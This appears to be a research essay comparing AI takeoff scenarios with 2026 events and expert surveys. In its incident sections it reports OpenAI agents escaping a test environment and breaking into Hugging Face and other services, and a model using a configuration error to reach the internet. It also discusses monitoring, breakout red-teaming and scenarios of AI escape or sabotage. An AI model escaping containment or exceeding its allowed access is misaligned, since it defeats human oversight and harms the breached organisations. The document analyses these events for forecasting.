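Holding one model back doesn't keep its skills scarce for long. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 may well be weaker than Mythos, but anyone can download it.

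By July people were using the name "Mythos" generically. In *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that the situation is out of control. So even a scenario that depends on one datable decision has a series of shocks before that decision.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

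No data series can show whether this was a jump, because the Epoch index tracks test scores and nobody had published a running count of unauthorised actions by AI agents. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Agents may have become much worse behaved, or the incidents may have come to light only because someone looked for them.

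OpenAI's conduct changed in ways that cost it money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause whatever triggers an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), using company records of staff time, reports 77 per cent more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September than in January, with growth picking up after the intrusion.

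These are the company's own figures, and the intrusion doesn't explain all of them. OpenAI told reporters it was tightening its standards anyway as its models improved, according to Axios. It could also reduce the monitoring at any time, though that would be hard to justify if another incident followed.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The reasons were the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

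In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the columnist Siegler (2026) compared that month to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so the August measures had not closed every gap. OpenAI paused again, this time also stopping its own staff from using its most advanced models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

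Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Work sped up again after the pauses. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Some of that increase is probably a rebound, since staff had gone without the best models for part of September. OpenAI released new versions of its GPT-6 models in November. The pauses ended within weeks, but the monitoring that came with them was still in place in the autumn.

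### A call to slow down and what followed

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that "Saturday may go down as the day AI changed."

These were all statements, and visible conduct hardly changed for two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. On 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and on 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

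Anthropic later took more substantial steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November that independent evaluators had begun working inside the company. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes the delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and over 100 more employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

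Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the strongest sceptical case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't check that the delay happened. The company had already disclosed the delay to investors as a risk in October, and presented it as leadership on safety only after its shares began trading in November. Still, a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something.

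Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

None of these delays could show up in the index, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that nobody slowed down. At 14 points a year, the index rises about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 in six weeks. Even at 29 points a year, the rate METR measured at Anthropic, it would rise 3.3 points in six weeks, and smaller experiments continue during a delay. The 90 per cent interval around o1's score alone is 2.8 points wide.

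Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. A six-week delay is tiny by his standard, though it could still matter if it is the first of many.

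The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has produced less so far. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

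### The four tests side by side

| Event | Break in a measured series | Lasting change in practice | Hard to reverse | Recognised at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | In use, but not in capability | Yes: rivals launched chatbots | Yes, by spring 2023 | Yes, within weeks |
| Altman's removal, November 2023 | No: GPT-4 led throughout | Partly: three directors left | No: reversed in five days | Yes |
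| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | No: never held the record | Perhaps: OpenAI released open models | The weights, yes; the market fall, no | Yes, but it overstated the gain in capability |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Disputed for capability; spike in disclosed vulnerabilities | Yes: four months held back, plans for government vetting | Probably: similar skills are spreading | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Unknown: no earlier count | Yes, so far: costly monitoring, more safety work | Partly | Yes |
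| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | No: too short to show | The pauses ended; new controls remained | No: training restarted within weeks | Partly: commentators asked how much they meant |
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | No: METR found faster progress | Partly: evaluators, a six-week delay | No: voluntary | Yes, the next day |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Too early: first deadline 31 December | No: voluntary | Yes, as a promise |

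No event clearly passes all four tests. The changes that were hardest to reverse came from things that spread to many people, such as chatbots, model weights and hacking skills. Decisions made by a few people were mostly easy to undo, at least while the company still needed its staff and could restart its computers. A plot with a decisive vote depends on roughly the opposite pattern.

### How AI 2027 has done

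In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the pace of actual progress with each numerical prediction their scenario made for 2025. They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A note added in July, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data, raised this to about 75 per cent.

The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58 to 66 per cent. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, figures they consider a worse guide.

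The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at around $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario has two curves for the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, because the published graph contained an error. Progress was on schedule by one curve and a third too slow by the other.

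If progress had continued at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the takeoff that the scenario places within 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would have run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

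By November, METR's report had led the same group to forecast an earlier takeoff. Test scores can rise more slowly than a scenario predicts in one year, and research can speed up more than it predicts in the next. Naam disputes that research has sped up more than predicted, because the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

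The scenario also describes events, and some of them have had counterparts.

| Event in *AI 2027* | When it happens in the story | Real counterpart by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy AI assistants for everyday tasks | Mid-2025 | Yes: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025, which few people used |
| Coding agents start to transform programming | From 2025 | Yes: Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 |
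| One company leads by three to nine months | Throughout | Doubtful: Amodei puts American companies rarely more than a few months apart |
| China steals the leading model | February 2027 | None publicly known |
| A company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety work | September 2027 | Only loosely: the July intrusion was a different kind of misconduct |
| Officials and company leaders jointly oversee the leading lab | Autumn 2027 | Only loosely: under the accord, each company's own board does the overseeing |
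| The lab slows down after a warning (one ending) | From October 2027 | Partly: OpenAI's pauses, which lasted weeks |

Alexander credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. He also credits it with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", Anthropic's model, though that match is looser. The general trend towards coding agents was easier to foresee than the scenario's later events.

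The events that partly matched the scenario came about a year early. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were much less capable than the fictional Agent-4, so OpenAI could stop them, study what they had done and carry on. People who want time to prepare should hope for early warnings like this from weaker systems. Such warnings also give companies practice at restarting quickly.

### One moment or several shocks

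In several ways, 2026 resembles the many-actor accounts, especially Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*. A few companies were closely matched, their systems sometimes did things they were forbidden to do, and the companies kept using them because they were so useful. Christiano's worry that quick fixes could prevent a useful scare also fits, since OpenAI dealt with its September failure in 11 days.

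Recent events don't fit Hobbhahn's scenario perfectly, because no incident stops the work in that scenario, whereas OpenAI stopped parts of its own work twice. Each shock also left in place a monitoring system, resident evaluators or a set of deadlines. If these additions accumulate, they could become the kind of gradual, shared process that Critch prefers to a single pivotal act.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI's capabilities had undergone "a smooth, unyielding increase" while the public mood changed. That describes 2022 to 2025 well, apart from the change of slope in September 2024. Whether it describes 2026 depends on how much of the recent acceleration is real.

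This is only weak evidence against the single-moment accounts, which also expect shocks. *AI 2027* has a theft, a leak and a public outcry before the vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year like 2026 had an 80 per cent chance of happening if the many-actor accounts are right and a 60 per cent chance if the single-moment ones are. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now give the many-actor accounts a probability of about 57 per cent.

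Better evidence of a turning point would be a lab pulling a year ahead of the others, or a shock after which governments imposed a binding rule on companies. Neither had happened by early December 2026. If neither has happened by the time AI does most AI research, the case for a single decisive moment will be much weaker.

Some of the autumn's events are too recent to judge as turning points. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the fictional Sable could have solved but chose not to. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move in early December to encryption that quantum computers can't break, after recent advances in cryptography. The White House said that week that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

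If Abbott is right that a turning point can be recognized only after the new course has held for a while, it will take at least another year to tell whether the events of 2026 were turning points. A few checks will come sooner. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its security isn't good enough by January, and the accord's auditors are due by the end of December. An extension would do the company some harm, as would an auditor publishing bad news.

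## What scenario authors believe compared with what they write

A writer may plot a scenario around a sudden takeoff because they expect one or because it is easier to narrate. Many scenario authors have given probabilities, answered critics or published models, so we can compare their plots with what they say they believe.

### Three explanations

A scenario may include a decisive moment because the author expects one, because it suits the story, or because it helps readers act. If the author expects one, the plot should match the odds the author gives elsewhere and change when the author's beliefs do. If the moment is there to suit the story, the author's models and survey answers should show less sudden change than the stories. If it is there to help readers act, anything the author writes to prompt action should contain a decision, whatever the author expects to happen.

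Some writers who believe in gradual change have published scenarios of sudden disaster, so those scenarios aren't their own forecasts. Others have slowed a story down to make it believable, so they weren't adding suddenness for effect. Some calls to action have no decision in their plots, which counts against the usefulness explanation.

### Plots and beliefs, author by author

The table compares scenario plots with beliefs their writers have stated elsewhere, sometimes years earlier or later, so the comparison can only be rough.

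| Author | Plot | Stated belief about speed | Stated belief about the number of actors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) | One lab leads, takeoff lasts about a year, a committee votes | Median dates later than the story's; in February 2026, a takeoff of about two years | A lead of 3–9 months in 2025, little lead by 2026 | Moderate on speed, larger on the single lab |
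| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* (2026) | Two governments delay superintelligence by ten years | Superhuman AI within 1 to 10 years | Close rivals who won't slow down on their own | Large, and the group says so |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable (2025) | One AI escapes from one company | Could be faster than the story, or take years | One AI is enough, but others would soon follow | The story is slower than they think possible |
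| Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019) | Gradual, many systems | The economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Many | None obvious |
| Hobbhahn, *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) | Many dangers at once | Six months to three years from transformative AI to superintelligence | At least three labs within six months of one another | None, but he describes only futures that end badly |
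| A writer for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity | Everyone on Earth dies one day | Slow takeoff is far more likely | Not clear | Very large |

Christiano and Hobbhahn come closest to writing what they believe. Hobbhahn explains in *Catastrophe through Chaos* that his default scenario used to be something like Christiano's, with AI systems scheming against people much earlier in the story. He came to expect something messier and wrote that instead.

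Even so, Hobbhahn warns that this is his median scenario for catastrophe, not his median scenario overall. He finds it plausible that AI development goes very well. If a writer gave catastrophe a hypothetical 20 per cent chance and honestly described a typical one, the story would leave out the other 80 per cent of futures, and readers couldn't work out the 20 per cent from it.

The writer for 80,000 Hours is the clearest case against the idea that writers depict fast takeoff because they expect it. One reader complained that the story skipped every intermediate step and had everyone die. The writer replied that people should expect sudden death if an AI improves itself very quickly, and that guessing which weapon it would use would only make the story less likely to be right. But the writer thought slow takeoff far more likely, and included the story because a significant fraction of people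 working on AI safety considered this kind of catastrophe the most likely.

None of the three explanations covers that motive, because the writer was passing on other people's forecast. The article still misled at least one reader, who wondered why the field spent so much time on the worst outcome and so little on the most plausible one. The writer thought the article's more abstract first half, about the ways an AI could gain power, was more likely to be correct than the stories in the second half, but the comments were mostly about the stories.

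Yudkowsky and Soares's story doesn't fit the storytelling explanation in its simple form, because the needs of the story slowed Sable's rise instead of making it more sudden. The part they firmly believe is the ending, which they expect by almost any route. No vote decides the outcome of Sable's story either. The book calls for an international ban on building superintelligence, but makes the case outside the story.

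*AI 2027* gives mixed support to the forecast explanation. Its takeoff was roughly what its authors expected, within a factor of about two, and their plots changed when they came to expect a smaller lead. But the scenario's date stayed the same while their median forecasts moved later. The accompanying forecasts cover computing power, dates, takeoff, AI goals and security, so there is no obvious number to compare with the committee's vote.

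Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts, is much less certain than the published plot suggests. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, since it could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". A story can follow only one of these paths, and averaging them would give a moderate takeoff, which he might think less likely than either.

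*AI 2040* fits the usefulness explanation best, because its central decision is made by the governments its authors want to persuade. Hobbhahn is the counterexample, because he also wants readers to act but his scenario has no decision for them to make.

Authors can also describe a plot as a forecast later. At the start of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project writes that *AI 2027* "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. This treats the slowdown ending, originally a hopeful alternative, as half of a prediction. The wording makes sense as a summary of what the group fears, but a reader who starts with *AI 2040* will think the earlier scenario claimed more than it did.

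### What researchers expect

Few AI researchers write scenarios, so surveys are a better guide to what the field believes. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 of the 135 they contacted replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have led to it.

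| Scenario | Average probability, given an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence, as in Bostrom's best-known scenario | 16% |
| Christiano, part 1: people gradually lose influence | 18% |
| Christiano, part 2: AI systems seek influence, then a crisis | 16% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

In the survey, safety researchers gave the most famous plot about a one-in-six chance. Some of the "other" answers were variations on it, so its real share was higher, but counting all of them would bring it to at most 41 per cent. The two gradual scenarios together got 34 per cent. The survey predates ChatGPT, but many of the famous scenarios date from the same period.

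AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In one question, respondents rate how likely it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

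*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was "about even" (41–60 per cent) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. About 300 people answered this question in 2023. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 12 per cent answered "quite likely", 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". Exactly half chose one of the last two answers, so the median was only just "about even".

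Respondents also estimated the chance of particular events after HLMI arrives. In all three surveys, the median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. In 2023, the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore doesn't expect a takeoff of a year or two, like the one in *AI 2027*, but does take the possibility seriously. The takeoff in *AI 2027* also starts from a superhuman coder, which is a lower bar than HLMI, so it ought to have further to go.

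These answers about how explosive the years after HLMI would be barely changed, even though respondents now expected HLMI much sooner. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, the year by which respondents gave HLMI even odds moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one.

The fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, puts the date at 2042. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The question didn't specify how the disaster would happen, so the rise could come from people who fear a sudden takeover or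 people who fear a gradual one.

The wording of these surveys greatly affects the results. The date of even odds was 2042 when the organisers asked about automating every task, and 2098 when they asked about automating every occupation. A scenario's date can therefore be compared with a survey median only if both refer to the same event.

### The labs and the universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025 with researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes better at coding, then handles parts of research and finally runs whole projects, but they disagreed about what would follow.

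The researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. A plot in which a single breakthrough soon sets off an intelligence explosion therefore combines two views that the same people tend not to hold.

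One scientist at a leading company rejected the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement isn't happening until one day somebody gets it to work, and expected something much more gradual. Six participants worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. Three doubted that a lab could hold its advantage even if it kept its models to itself.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample wasn't random. The interviews also show that stated beliefs are an imperfect test of a scenario's plot, because what people say about takeoff depends partly on their audience. A PhD student said that academics who raise these ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers, by contrast, said that their leaders encouraged such discussions, and sceptics pointed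 out that labs have investors to impress.

A newer but weaker survey also separates breakthroughs from self-improvement. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article in Romanian. About 52 per cent said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. About 26 per cent said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already existed. If they are right, the feedback loop has already started, with no agreed start date. The sample is small, and researchers who answer an online survey about AI risk may not be typical.

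### Many kinds of catastrophe

Surveys that list many dangers tend to find concern spread across them. In late 2025, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

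Each expert also named three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power 23.5 per cent and disinformation 22.1 per cent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 at random, each would have got 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern got only about twice that. This spread looks more like Hobbhahn's scenario than like a story with one villain. But the panel counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than extinction, and a risk could meet it without threatening human control.

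The Forecasting Research Institute described several speeds of AI progress to its panel of AI experts and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the world of 2030 looked most like the rapid version. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected. The same average could come from a panel that thinks rapid progress very unlikely, if everyone is certain that 23 per cent will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will agree on something slower.

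The panel also disagreed widely about what AI would achieve. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30 per cent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. If the proof credited to Claude and Levent Alpöge in late 2026 holds up, the sceptical quarter's estimates were far too low, and the proof came within about a year.

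### Where the arguments divide

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give for their views. It was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, and it draws on long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises and conclusions, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 reconstructions without reservation.

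Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other disagreements. About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes and effects, 26 per cent were about forecasts, 19 per cent were about current facts, and 11 per cent were about values.

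Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with defences improving alongside it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, expects systems that keep modifying themselves and a failure that allows no second chance. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

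Koçak and colleagues then grouped the arguments by the question they addressed. They counted 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments about how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge. Ten of the optimistic arguments were that AI progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to a sudden leap. Others were that data centres take years to build, or that improving one part of a complex system creates a bottleneck elsewhere.

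Among the pessimists, 11 arguments were that technology is growing faster than human wisdom and oversight, ten that self-improving AI will escape control, and nine that rapid progress will outrun safety work. Only the arguments about safety work explicitly describe a sudden transition. The most common argument would apply equally to a twenty-year takeoff if institutions improved even more slowly. None of the three requires one lab to be far ahead, so a person can be very worried about speed without expecting the events of *AI 2027*.

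These counts cover what one podcast host's guests said in public, so they don't show how many researchers hold each view. The method also pairs people who never spoke to each other, so a misunderstanding that a short conversation would clear up can look like a disagreement.

Some of the dispute may also arise because some people track overall AI performance and others track particular skills. Overall performance can rise steadily while one skill jumps, and that skill could be the one that matters in a scenario. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which AI models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

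### Why fame is a poor guide

People don't come across AI scenarios at random, so a reader who knows five, three of them sudden, can't safely conclude that most experts expect a sudden takeoff. Suppose one scenario in six has a sudden takeoff, and a reader is five times as likely to hear of a sudden one as of a gradual one. On average, half of the scenarios the reader knows will then be sudden.

Selection affects which scenarios get written as well as which get read. People who expect a disaster soon have the strongest reason to spend months describing one, while a researcher who thinks a disaster unlikely will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. This could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more. Either way, the people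 most likely to write scenarios aren't typical of their field.

Retelling also makes one forecast look like several. Someone might read *AI 2027*, watch a video based on it and then read the variant with three rival labs, though all three originate with the same small group. A 40-minute film about Sable spreads the story without adding to the number of researchers who independently expected it.

Surveys can be wrong, as some of the panel's sceptics about mathematics apparently were, and a famous scenario can still be right. But to learn how many researchers expect a sudden takeoff, a reader needs answers from people who have never written a scenario.
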